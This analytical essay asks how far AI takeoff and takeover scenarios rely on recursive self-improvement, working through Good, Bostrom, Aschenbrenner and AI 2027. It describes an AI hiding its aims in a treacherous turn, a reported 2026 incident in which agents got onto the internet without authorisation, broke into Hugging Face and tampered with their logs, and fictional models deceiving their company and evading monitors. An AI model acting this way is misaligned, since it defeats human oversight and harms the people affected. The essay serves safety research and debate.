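# Do AI Takeoff and Loss-of-Control Stories Depend on AI Improving Itself?

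## What does it mean for AI to improve itself?

Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems produce better AI systems, which in turn produce better ones. The term covers both a system that alters itself and a system that builds a successor. Computer scientists have speculated about it since the 1950s, and many accounts of AI catastrophe depend on it. In these accounts, AI takes over AI research, progress speeds up, and the people meant to oversee the results cannot keep up. By 2026, AI companies were discussing it as a practical goal and, in part, as the way they already worked.

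### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, wrote in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spending more to reach that of a human baby, and then that of a baby Newton. People would educate this last machine, teach it how it works, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good used "explosive" to mean progress far faster than any science had ever seen, and guessed that it would happen in 1978.

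The version that people usually quote comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. Suppose there is an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can. If people designed it, it can design a machine better than itself.
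4. The better machine can do the same in its turn, and so can the next.
5. So there will be an "intelligence explosion", which leaves human intelligence far behind.

Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good left step 4 implicit. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, and many quotations of the passage stop there. The full sentence, which the blog post *Good 1964* reprints, adds the condition that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under ...".

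Most people who grant step 1 will grant steps 2 and 3. But a machine's ability to design a better one doesn't determine how much better the new machine will be, how soon it will arrive, or whether the gains will continue. The argument depends on what the philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This thesis could be false. Chalmers imagines a series in which a 10% gain in intelligence allows only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in that series designs a better one, so Good's first four steps hold, but the gains compound to only about 21% and there is no intelligence explosion.

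Chalmers also allows for "defeaters", meaning anything that stops a system from using its abilities, whether a disaster, a lack of motive, or people who deliberately prevent it. The argument makes only a weak claim about speed. Chalmers writes that superintelligence would come "soon after" AI passes the human level, but he means within decades, much slower than most people imagine when they hear "explosion".

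Chalmers shows that the argument works for any ability that can be used to increase itself, such as programming, and not only for general intelligence. Other abilities then improve only to the extent that they correlate with that ability. Scientific skill plausibly would improve, and wisdom perhaps less so.

### Peter out or explode

Good did not describe how the feedback would behave. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement", tried to do so in a series of blog posts in December 2008. *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) compares two ways of using the interest from a bond. If an investor spends it, the total interest received grows in a straight line, y = mt. If the investor buys more bonds with it, the investment grows in proportion to its size, dy/dt = my, which gives compound growth, y = e^(mt). An AI that rewrites its own way of thinking likewise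 feeds its output back into its input.

Yudkowsky expected a real AI's self-improvement either to peter out, because improvements stop yielding further improvements, or to "go FOOM", his word for a runaway rise. He did not expect smooth compound growth, because research comes in jumps, bottlenecks and windfalls, and feedback magnifies all of them. An outcome in between would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, a "keyhole" that he thought AI was unlikely to pass through. He gave no numbers, and doubted that any mathematics could predict how the process would unfold.

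Readers objected, and one asked how anyone could rule out an intermediate speed if nobody can do the mathematics. Yudkowsky answered that the human timescale is a narrow band in a huge range of possible speeds, and that AI would probably miss it. The same reader replied that AI *starts* inside the band, since people do all the early work of improving it. That reply has held up well, because AI has entered AI research gradually, over several years, and people have still done much of the work at each stage.

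A detail of the 2008 post has also held up. Yudkowsky thought the decisive moment would come when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do. It would need to be able to rewrite the field's standard textbook, not just its own source code.

### From one program to a company's research

People used to picture self-improving AI as a single program that edits itself. Yampolskiy (2015) wrote in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* that such software "has been a dream of computer scientists since the inception of the field". Modern AI models do not fit this picture well, because their abilities lie mostly in billions of numbers set during training, and no one, human or machine, can improve those numbers by reading through them and correcting mistakes. To get a substantially better model, a company needs better training methods, better data or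 more compute (the computing hardware and operations used to train AI systems, run them and test research ideas). The self-improvement loop therefore involves the whole process of AI research, from having ideas and writing code to running experiments and interpreting the results.

According to *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, Anthropic's staff wrote their own code and documents from 2021 to 2023. Between 2023 and 2025, they asked chatbots for short pieces of code and copied the output into their editors. Coding agents then began to write and edit whole files. By mid-2026, autonomous agents were running code themselves and handing hours of work to other agents, and Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company adopted. In the last stage of Anthropic's timeline, dated "20XX" and labeled "closing the loop", agents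 build and train models themselves, and future versions of Claude could improve Claude continuously.

Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for that last stage, at which an AI system designs and develops its own successor with no human help. Anthropic says that it has not reached this stage and that reaching it is not inevitable. In its account, its agents still lack the judgement to decide which problems matter, which results to trust, and when to give up on an approach. Ord uses the term much more broadly, for everything from people doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and for loops in which progress dies out as well as loops in which it accelerates dramatically. The broad usage is safer because it does not assume what the loop will do.

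Companies and investors are now putting money into self-improving AI, which is a reason to read company accounts of it carefully. OpenAI sponsored a conference on the subject in San Francisco, and a start-up called Recursive Superintelligence raised $650 million, as The Information reported in *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*. DeepLearning.AI's *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who saw in Anthropic's essay "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs".

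### Whose "self"?

When a fleet of agents and a staff of people replace the single program, it becomes unclear what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. Salvaggio (2026) raised this point in November in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Today's agents are many instances of the same trained model, and a closed loop of them has no source of variety. Salvaggio compares it to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the echoes turn into noise. The loop also needs some signal of what counts as better. Automatic checks provide one for code and mathematics, which is why models have improved so much there, but this doesn't show that they are improving at the other skills AI research requires.

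Salvaggio cites as evidence a study from the summer of 2026. The study gave agents the research questions behind unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Those researchers then graded the agents' attempts. The agents could build the infrastructure for an experiment, but they did badly at nearly everything after that and kept going when an approach had plainly failed.

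This matters for full automation, because if agents cannot recognise a dead end, people have to do it for them. It matters much less for the claim that AI can speed up research, because an AI company's staff bring in ideas from outside and every experiment returns a result that the model did not make up.

The word "self" matters little here. Good wrote in 1962 that if machines communicated closely enough, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or ...". Identity does matter when it comes to an AI's goals. Good noticed that a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement. In a story where one AI with one set of goals gains power by building successors, those goals have to survive every handover from one system to the next, which isn't necessary in a story where research merely gets faster.

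### Four things that go by one name

People arguing about self-improvement often conflate four developments, each of which can happen without the next: AI that helps researchers, full automation of AI research, self-sustaining acceleration, and an intelligence explosion.

AI *helps researchers* when people work faster with it. Researchers call the size of this effect labour uplift, and it is not the same as faster AI progress. Suppose AI makes nine tenths of a project instantaneous and leaves the last tenth at human speed. The project then goes ten times as fast, and improving the AI's part further can't speed it up any more. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, with human review becoming the bottleneck as Claude wrote more code. AI can therefore help a great deal without reaching *full automation*, where AI systems do all the research without people.

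Full automation does not necessarily lead to *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI's own contribution keeps speeding up progress without growth in human staff, compute or other outside inputs. If a company replaced a thousand researchers with agents that produced the same total output, its research would be fully automated but no faster. If the agents produced ten times as much, progress would jump to a higher speed, but it would keep accelerating only if the research labour added by each generation of agents outpaced the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

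In another post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky replied to a reader who said that computer progress was already recursive because chip engineers use computers. His test for a strong loop was to estimate how much more slowly Intel's engineers in 2008 would develop the next generation of chips if they had only computers from 1998, and how much faster they would develop it with sealed computers from 2018. If neither change would make much difference, the engineers have useful tools but a weak loop. The same test works for an AI laboratory and its newest model.

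Acceleration could also begin before full automation. Anthropic argues that its gains would compound even if Claude never acquired good research judgement, because each person could direct more and more work. By Amdahl's law, the gains would keep compounding only as long as the share of the work left to people kept shrinking. People may therefore still be doing some of the research at the *self-improvement step*, the point at which AI does so much of it that each generation markedly speeds up the development of the next.

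An *intelligence explosion* is an acceleration driven by AI that fits years of AI progress into months or less. Many accelerations would be too slow or stop too early to qualify. If the pace of research rose by 10% every year, it would take about 26 years to reach twelve times its starting level, the speed at which a year's progress fits into a month. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) gives world population as an example of an acceleration that did not last. It grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model predicted that it would reach infinity by 2026, but demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. Anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion has to explain why the acceleration will last, not just show that it has been steep so far.

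A *software* intelligence explosion comes from better algorithms, data and code alone, while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. Much of the recent mathematical work concerns this case. Ord points out that the models tend to include AI that needs less compute to run, so that the same chips support more AI workers, but leave out AI that becomes more intelligent. He calls this a "labour explosion" and treats it as a lower bound, since the AI workers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

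### Takeoff, misalignment and loss of control

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, and a slow one lasts years or decades. Usage varies. According to Thorstad, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff "fast" only if it lasted minutes, hours or days, and "moderate" if it lasted months or years.

A discontinuity is a large jump in capability between one system and the one before it, whatever the cause. The forum post *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that discontinuity should be distinguished from speed, since progress can be very fast and still follow a smooth curve. It contrasts guns, which started out worse than crossbows and improved gradually, with nuclear weapons, which do not work until every part is in place. On this view, the feedback from using AI in AI research looks more like the development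 of guns, because AI that helps a little comes before AI that helps a lot.

Sudden jumps in capability do not require self-improvement either. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky called self-improvement the biggest factor but "nowhere near being the only" one. An AI might suddenly gain computing power by renting machines on the internet or taking over badly defended ones. A few final changes to a design might turn a mediocre system into a brilliant one, as may have happened between apes and humans. About a decade later, he preferred to speak of "capability gain" in general, and pointed to programs that had quickly become superb at the board game Go without redesigning themselves.

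Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that act against their interests. If developers can retrain a misaligned chatbot or switch it off, people are still in control of it. Good's phrase "docile enough" does not distinguish between the two. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor, human or AI, to overpower all the others. A company could hold such a lead through an AI that obeys it perfectly. People could also lose control to many AI systems without any one of them holding such a lead.

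## What does self-improvement do in a takeover story?

Writers on AI catastrophe often disagree about how much the case for it depends on AI improving itself. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), a sceptical essay, calls the intelligence explosion the "foundational premise" of the whole case. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) notes that some people assume this, but he disagrees. He says an intelligence explosion would make an important difference, but serious risks can arise without one.

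Both could be right about different stories. One way to find out is to remove the self-improvement step from each story, keep everything else, and see which steps no longer follow.

### The deletion test

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew up a model that makes the test easy to run. They used a fault tree, a diagram from fields such as nuclear safety that starts from an accident and works down through the events that could combine to cause it. In their tree, catastrophe requires all of six conditions:

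- Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
- Someone builds a "seed AI" that can start the process.
- Containment fails.
- The designers fail to make the AI's goals safe.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it.

Removing the self-improvement step leaves Barrett and Baum's tree with no route to catastrophe because they chose to model only catastrophes that come about through self-improvement. They said that other AI scenarios might also do great harm.

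Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, worried that people could fairly object to a single detailed story because all its details are unlikely to come true together. He preferred the form "A or B or C could happen". His table lists an intelligence explosion as one of several ways for AI to become powerful. Others include spare hardware, a few especially dangerous skills, and a gradual shift of power from people to machines. A particular takeover story can therefore depend on an intelligence explosion even though AI catastrophe in general does not.

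If we delete the self-improvement step and keep everything else, people still do research, buy chips and use AI as a tool, but no generation of AI markedly speeds up the next. The reason the step never comes also matters. If AI never becomes good at research, it may also be too weak to overpower anyone, and the test then removes much more than the step. It is fairer to suppose that AI does become good at research, but that new ideas get harder to find so quickly that progress doesn't accelerate, or that governments forbid the self-improvement loop. Even then, deleting the step may change other parts of the story. Sotala (2016) noted in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that spare hardware, faster-running AI and an intelligence explosion can each contribute to the others.

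The step can do five jobs in a story:

- It supplies superhuman ability.
- It shortens the time for warning and correction.
- It gives one project or one AI a decisive lead.
- It removes people from the work of building and checking AI.
- It sets the date.

Few stories use it for all five, and each job has other candidates.

### Ability, and when it arrives

In the classic takeover story, an AI starts out about as capable as its makers and becomes far more capable by improving itself. Ordinary scaling might produce the same gain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, estimated that the compute used in notable frontier training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together, these amount to more than tenfold growth a year in effective compute,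 during a period when people did nearly all the research. The largest training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before running into power shortages and other limits, which would take about six years at 4.5-fold a year.

If scaling alone would eventually produce superhuman AI, removing self-improvement from the story only delays the takeover. A forecast of catastrophe by a particular year can then fail even though the reasoning behind it still holds. If scaling would stall before reaching superhuman ability, removing self-improvement also removes the AI that the story is about.

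A new type of AI is another candidate. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) expects today's language models to be replaced by AI that learns more like the human brain. He guesses that once such a system did anything impressive, it would need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to become superintelligent, which a small human team could supply. His main evidence is that humans invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design. This is good evidence that a very general learning algorithm exists, but much weaker evidence that anyone will find it soon or that so little further work would make it superintelligent.

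Enough copies of an AI might also make superhuman intelligence unnecessary for a takeover. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky (2022) assumed an AI that was no smarter than a person and needed much more computing power to train than to run. Whoever trained it could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equivalent to roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

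Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) made a similar estimate with more recent figures in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a September paper whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and the paper's estimate for a day of a researcher's work is about 500,000 tokens. That gives 20 million researchers, which Chan, Winter and colleagues widen to a range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that an expert-level system would cost about as much to run as current ones. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, expects millions of copies that each work at 10 to 100 times human speed.

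Chan and colleagues use this workforce as the starting point of an explosion, but it would exist even if its research led nowhere. Copying cannot produce the first expert-level system, so something else has to get AI that far. Chan and colleagues also concede that a vast number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. But a takeover may not require genius in every field. Sotala argues that an AI would need only "crucial capabilities", such as cyberwarfare, biological warfare or social manipulation, at a level the world's defences could not match.

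### Less time to notice and correct

Faster AI progress leaves people less time between the first alarming behaviour and a system that they cannot stop. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this by imagining the events of 1925–2025 compressed into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Because people would not speed up along with events, the effect is closer to a century of normal length in which everyone is awake for an hour and forty minutes a day. Ord applies the point to AI companies, arguing that self-improvement would probably speed up AI's capabilities relative to safety research, deliberation within the company, and society's ability to understand and respond.

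Sceptics reverse this reasoning. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps chains of argument about AI risk, includes the inference that without a fast takeoff society has time "to observe, debate, and respond". Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in an analysis for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, also linked a slow takeoff with more time for safety work.

Without self-improvement, people have more time to respond, but Carlsmith gives reasons to doubt that they would use it well. He expects "warning shots", in which weaker systems lie or break out of test environments and people catch them. But people may recognise the problem and still fail to solve it. Developers who penalise a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable systems will also misbehave less often where someone would catch them, whether or not their aims have improved, so warnings may become rarer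 as the danger grows. A takeover story can do without self-improvement here if it also assumes that people have years of warning and respond badly. Someone who trusts governments and companies to respond well will find such a story much less convincing than the fast version.

Time can also run short without self-improvement. If chips are plentiful when the first human-level system appears, its owner can run it very fast or run a huge number of copies at once. This situation is called a hardware overhang. A sudden jump in ability from one design to the next would also leave little time. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, a forum post from a project that modelled the debate over AI risk, gives the example of copying a human brain into software, where doing 99% of the work would presumably produce far less than 99% of the ability.

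### A decisive lead

If each advance in AI speeds up the next, a project that is a few months ahead may pull away until nobody can catch it. But *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* points out that an explosion could instead accelerate progress for every project at once. It lists Yudkowsky as expecting an explosion that leaves power in few hands, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as expecting one with many comparably powerful systems.

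A sudden jump in capability produces a lead more reliably than self-improvement does, since one project will presumably make the jump first. Adamczewski argues in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* that the best-known early case for AI catastrophe, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, relies on such a jump for its claim that a single AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage. If so, whether a story of this type still works without self-improvement depends on whether anything else could cause the jump.

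Some takeover stories don't need a leader. Karnofsky argues that if AIs everywhere had aims at odds with people's and were willing to coordinate, a balance of power among their owners would not help, because the contest would be between all the AIs and all the people. Sotala adds that an AI that feared a rival might act early, despite poor odds of success. It could fail to take over and still kill ten million people or more.

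### People leave the work

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, define an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. By oversight they mean people understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. Automation could widen or narrow the gap, depending on whether oversight keeps up with the need. They propose ways to track the gap, such as telling an AI to sabotage experiments and seeing whether the company's monitoring catches the sabotage. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) objects that none of the proposed measures shows whether the staff still understand the work.

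This job doesn't require acceleration. A company that automated its research without speeding it up could still end up with nobody who could explain its models. People can also hand over decisions outside AI research. In one of Sotala's examples, an AI officially only advises a corporation, but its advice has never been wrong and no manager will risk their job by going against it. A slow handover like this, however, doesn't give the AI a chance to tamper with its successor's goals, as building the next AI would.

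### Three ways an explosion would raise risk

Chan and colleagues describe three ways in which an intelligence explosion would make advanced AI more dangerous, and these match the jobs fairly well.

AI capabilities could outgrow society's ability to steer them and adapt. Biological attacks, cyberattacks and upheaval in the labour market would all arrive sooner, with less time to prepare for them. Some defences would suffer more than others. In computer security, attack and defence might both move at the speed of AI. But a biological virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it out one person at a time.

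Oversight and control could weaken as people leave the work, because they would lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find problems. Misaligned systems could also "poison" the development of their successors or escape containment. Chan and colleagues illustrate the risk of escape with an incident from 2026, in which OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents to work on cybersecurity tests, isolated from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. This is strong evidence that containment can fail. But Chan and colleagues judge that AI's contribution to research has not yet reached the level that would trigger an explosion, so the incident doesn't show that an explosion causes such failures, and the danger would remain in a takeover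 story without one.

Checks on power could also erode, because they work only while no actor can vastly outthink the rest. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and its rivals might attack first to prevent that. This is the same kind of decisive lead, but held by a government that may have full control of its AI.

Chan and colleagues do not list superhuman ability separately, because they treat it as a result of an explosion. They also list reasons the harm might be smaller. AI could become superhuman in narrow fields long before it does so in general, it could speed up safety research as well, and rivals could acquire the same capabilities. Throughout, they claim that an explosion would *increase* risks that advanced AI poses even without one.

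### Necessary, sufficient, or a factor that raises the odds

A necessary condition for catastrophe is one it cannot happen without, and a sufficient condition is one that guarantees it. Something can also raise the odds without being either, as icy roads do for car crashes. In Barrett and Baum's tree, self-improvement is necessary but not sufficient, because safe goals or working containment would still prevent the disaster. The deletion test can show only whether self-improvement is necessary to the particular story being tested. It can't show whether people would lose control once self-improvement had happened.

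Some invented numbers show why the distinction matters. Suppose that the step has a 50% chance of happening, and that the chance of catastrophe is 30% if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The total risk is then

0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10% = 15% + 5% = 20%.

Although three quarters of this risk comes from futures in which the step happens, ruling out the step would only halve the risk, from 20% to 10%. The futures that would have included the step would still have the 10% risk of a world without it.

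People can also agree on the total and disagree completely about what the step contributes. In each row of this table, which is equally invented, the step has a 50% chance:

| View of the step | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Total risk | Risk if the step is ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the odds | 30% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Necessary | 40% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Makes no difference | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

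Proof that AI will never improve itself would end the worries of someone who thinks a takeover requires self-improvement, but it wouldn't reassure someone who thinks self-improvement makes no difference. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%, without explaining why, could hold either view.

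## How do the best-known fast-takeoff scenarios use it?

An author who writes a full scenario has to specify what AI self-improvement contributes, while someone who gives only a probability does not. Three works have done the most to shape how people picture a fast takeoff. *Superintelligence* (2014), by Nick Bostrom, analyses how one machine could come to dominate the world. *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, forecasts that automated research will soon produce superintelligence and set off a contest between states. *AI 2027* (April 2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, also formerly of OpenAI, and four co-authors, is a month-by-month story with two endings. All three include self-improvement, but its role differs between them.

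### Bostrom's equation and the crossover

Bostrom expressed the speed of a takeoff as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how little the system improves in response to that effort. Early on, people supply nearly all of the effort and the system itself supplies the rest. Bostrom's *crossover* is the point beyond which the system's own work produces most of its further improvement.

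A simple example shows what the crossover adds. Suppose people always supply one unit of effort, an AI of intelligence I supplies I units, and each unit of effort raises the AI's intelligence by one unit a year. Then dI/dt = 1 + I, and an AI that starts at zero reaches e^t − 1 after t years. It passes the crossover, at I = 1, after about eight months, and its intelligence after five years is 147. Without the AI's own effort, dI/dt = 1, so its intelligence is only 5 after five years and takes 147 years to reach 147.

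This example assumes that recalcitrance stays fixed. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the growing difficulty cancels the AI's growing effort, and progress well after the crossover is roughly linear, so an AI can pass the crossover without an explosion. If recalcitrance falls as the AI improves, growth is faster than exponential. People could also cause very fast progress before the AI contributed much, if recalcitrance fell far enough.

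Bostrom thought that recalcitrance might well be low around the human level, and several of his reasons have nothing to do with self-improvement. A project might lack only one key insight, its AI might be able to absorb most of what people have written, and there might be a hardware overhang. Some of this looks less likely now than it did in 2014, because language models were trained on much of the public internet years before they could do research, and AI companies are short of chips.

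### One machine takes over

Bostrom's takeover scenario has four phases. In the first, researchers build a "seed AI" that depends on them to improve it. In the second, the seed AI becomes better at AI design than they are and improves itself rapidly. Bostrom lists six "superpowers" such an AI might have: intelligence amplification, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An AI that has intelligence amplification can use it to acquire the other five. In the third phase, the AI plans in secret, hides its aims from its makers and gathers resources. In the fourth, it is strong enough to act openly, and it either attacks people directly or destroys them as a side effect of its building projects.

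Whether a single AI gets that far depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the leading project's head start. If the leader is a few months ahead and the takeoff lasts a week, the leader will finish before anyone else begins and gain a decisive strategic advantage. If the takeoff lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

Without self-improvement, Bostrom's story loses its second phase. The third and fourth phases require an AI with some of the superpowers, however it got them. If a missing insight were found when there was plenty of spare hardware, an AI could gain those abilities in a short takeoff, and the rest of the story would be almost unchanged. Otherwise, rival projects would reach superhuman ability at around the same time, and the story of one machine overpowering the world would fail.

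Bostrom's best-known warning, the "treacherous turn", would still apply without a fast takeoff. In this scenario, an AI behaves well while it is weak, because good behaviour serves its aims, and stops once it is strong enough to win. The turn depends on how strong the AI is compared with its overseers, so an AI that grew strong over twenty years could make it too.

### A decade of progress in a year

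Aschenbrenner counts progress in orders of magnitude, or "OOMs", each a factor of ten. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Situational Awareness* (2024), an abstract for a talk he gave there, training compute grows by about half an OOM a year, and better algorithms add the equivalent of another half. "Unhobbling", such as turning a chatbot into an agent, brings further gains. Aschenbrenner extended these trends and concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work of a human expert, was "strikingly plausible" by 2027.

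In this scenario, people do the research until companies can run the equivalent of about 100 million human researchers on their chips. These automated researchers then make a decade of algorithmic progress, at least a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency, in a year or less.

Aschenbrenner's claim of ten years of progress in one year is more modest than it sounds. He gets this tenfold speed-up from a research workforce more than 100,000 times larger than the few hundred people he thought a leading laboratory had. He therefore assumes that nearly all the extra labour is wasted, mainly because researchers also need compute to test their ideas. A critic has to argue that bottlenecks would slow progress even more than he assumes.

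Aschenbrenner's argument is weaker when he describes what a gain of five orders of magnitude would achieve. In a passage that AI Law Wiki's *Situational Awareness* reproduces, he compares it to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he describes as going from a preschooler to a smart high-school student. He then asks the reader to imagine the same jump starting from Alec Radford, one of OpenAI's most accomplished researchers. This assumes that a given gain in efficiency increases ability as much at the top of the human range as it did near the bottom, which is a version of Chalmers's proportionality thesis. Aschenbrenner's trend lines can't confirm that assumption, because they end before AI reaches the top of the human range.

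Without automated AI researchers, the forecast of AGI by 2027 would still depend on the same trends, since it never assumed them. Superintelligence would come later. At half an OOM a year from algorithms and another half from compute, five OOMs would take about five years, so the jump that Aschenbrenner expects by about 2028 would come around 2032. It could take much longer, since he also argued that spending on compute can't keep growing rapidly far beyond 2030. If the AI industry hasn't succeeded by the end of this decade, progress might be slow for a long time.

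Similarly, only some of Aschenbrenner's political forecasts depend on an intelligence explosion. Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, quotes his predictions that technology companies would each invest many hundreds of billions of dollars, and that within 12 to 24 months American laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party. Neither prediction needs an explosion. His prediction that superintelligence would become the United States' "most important national defense project" depends heavily on one. A lead of a few months would justify a crash programme if those months contained several years of progress, but at the ordinary pace a rival could soon catch up.

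Loss of control is a smaller part of Aschenbrenner's argument, and he attributes the danger mostly to speed. He thought people could solve the problem of controlling AI much smarter than themselves, but could easily fail during a rapid intelligence explosion, when methods that worked on one generation would have to work on a vastly more capable one within months. He would presumably worry much less if the same progress took a decade. The deletion test therefore weakens his case for catastrophe more than it weakens the cases in the other two works.

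### The multipliers in "AI 2027"

*Situational Awareness* gives one speed-up for the whole explosion, while *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, gives one for each stage. *AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Its central quantity is the speed-up, which it calls the "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier accounts for the time researchers spend waiting for experiments but excludes growth in compute. In the scenario, compute growth accounts for about half of ordinary progress, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up AI progress as a whole only about fivefold.

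In early 2026 the multiplier is 1.5. It reaches 3 in January 2027 with Agent-2. This model is nearly as good as the best human engineers at running experiments, but it has only mediocre "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. In March, Agent-3 automates coding completely. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders sped up thirtyfold. The multiplier rises only to 4, because experiments still take computing time and people still choose most of them. It reaches 10 in June and 25 in August. In September Agent-4 brings it to 50, and OpenBrain makes about a year's algorithmic progress every week.

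These figures come largely from *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the story. *Takeoff Forecast* defines four milestones. A *superhuman coder* does the coding of the best engineer 30 times faster, and cheaply enough for the company to run 30 copies for every human researcher. A *superhuman AI researcher* does the same for all AI research. A *superintelligent AI researcher* is better than the best human researcher by about twice as much as the best is better than a typical one. *Artificial superintelligence* is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task. For each gap between milestones, the forecast estimates how long people would take to cross it without AI help, then divides that time by a multiplier that rises along the way.

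| Milestone | Date in the story | Multiplier | Time for people alone to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 | 4 years (15% chance of no time at all) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 | – |

The last column is in effect a deletion test, since it uses the forecasters' own numbers to show the timeline without AI speeding up research. If OpenBrain had its superhuman coder in March 2027 but never used AI for research, it would get a superhuman AI researcher in about 2031, a superintelligent one in about 2050, and artificial superintelligence in about 2145. The multipliers shorten those 118 years to nine months.

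The forecast keeps training compute fixed, so these dates are too late if companies keep buying chips. If compute supplied half of all progress, as it has in the past, the wait would be roughly half as long, and superintelligence would arrive in the 2080s. The estimates are also extremely uncertain. The 80% range for the last gap runs from 2.4 years to a million years, and if each gap took the shortest time in its range, the three together would take only about six years. The claim that deleting the step "only delays" superintelligence could therefore mean anything from a short postponement to a delay longer than anyone can plan for. Kokotajlo and Lifland later added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

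### Does the misalignment come first?

In this story, misalignment begins before the intelligence explosion and becomes deliberate scheming during it. Agent-1, in late 2025, tells researchers what they want to hear, and in a few rigged tests it hides evidence that it has failed. Agent-2 is mostly aligned. Agent-3 is misaligned but doesn't work against OpenBrain, the company that built it. It covers up failures and makes weak results look better than they are. Researchers catch it in fewer lies as training continues, either because it has become more honest or because it has become better at lying. Agent-4 understands that its goals differ from OpenBrain's and is willing to deceive the company to achieve them.

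The root cause is how OpenBrain trains its models. It rewards them for succeeding at difficult tasks, and outside a narrow range of checkable questions, the training can't distinguish honest answers from ones that only look honest. This has little to do with self-improvement, because a company could make the same mistake however fast its AI was advancing.

Self-improvement makes the mistake harder to detect and correct. In March 2027, thousands of automated researchers help invent "neuralese", which lets a model think in long strings of numbers instead of English, so people can no longer read its reasoning. *AI 2027* acknowledges that if the first automated researchers still thought in mostly faithful English, misalignment would be much easier to notice and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". People might have invented neuralese without their help, since researchers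 at Meta published a version of the idea in 2024. People also need several days to verify a day of Agent-3's work, and OpenBrain then relies on Agent-3 to monitor Agent-4, whose thinking Agent-3 can't follow either.

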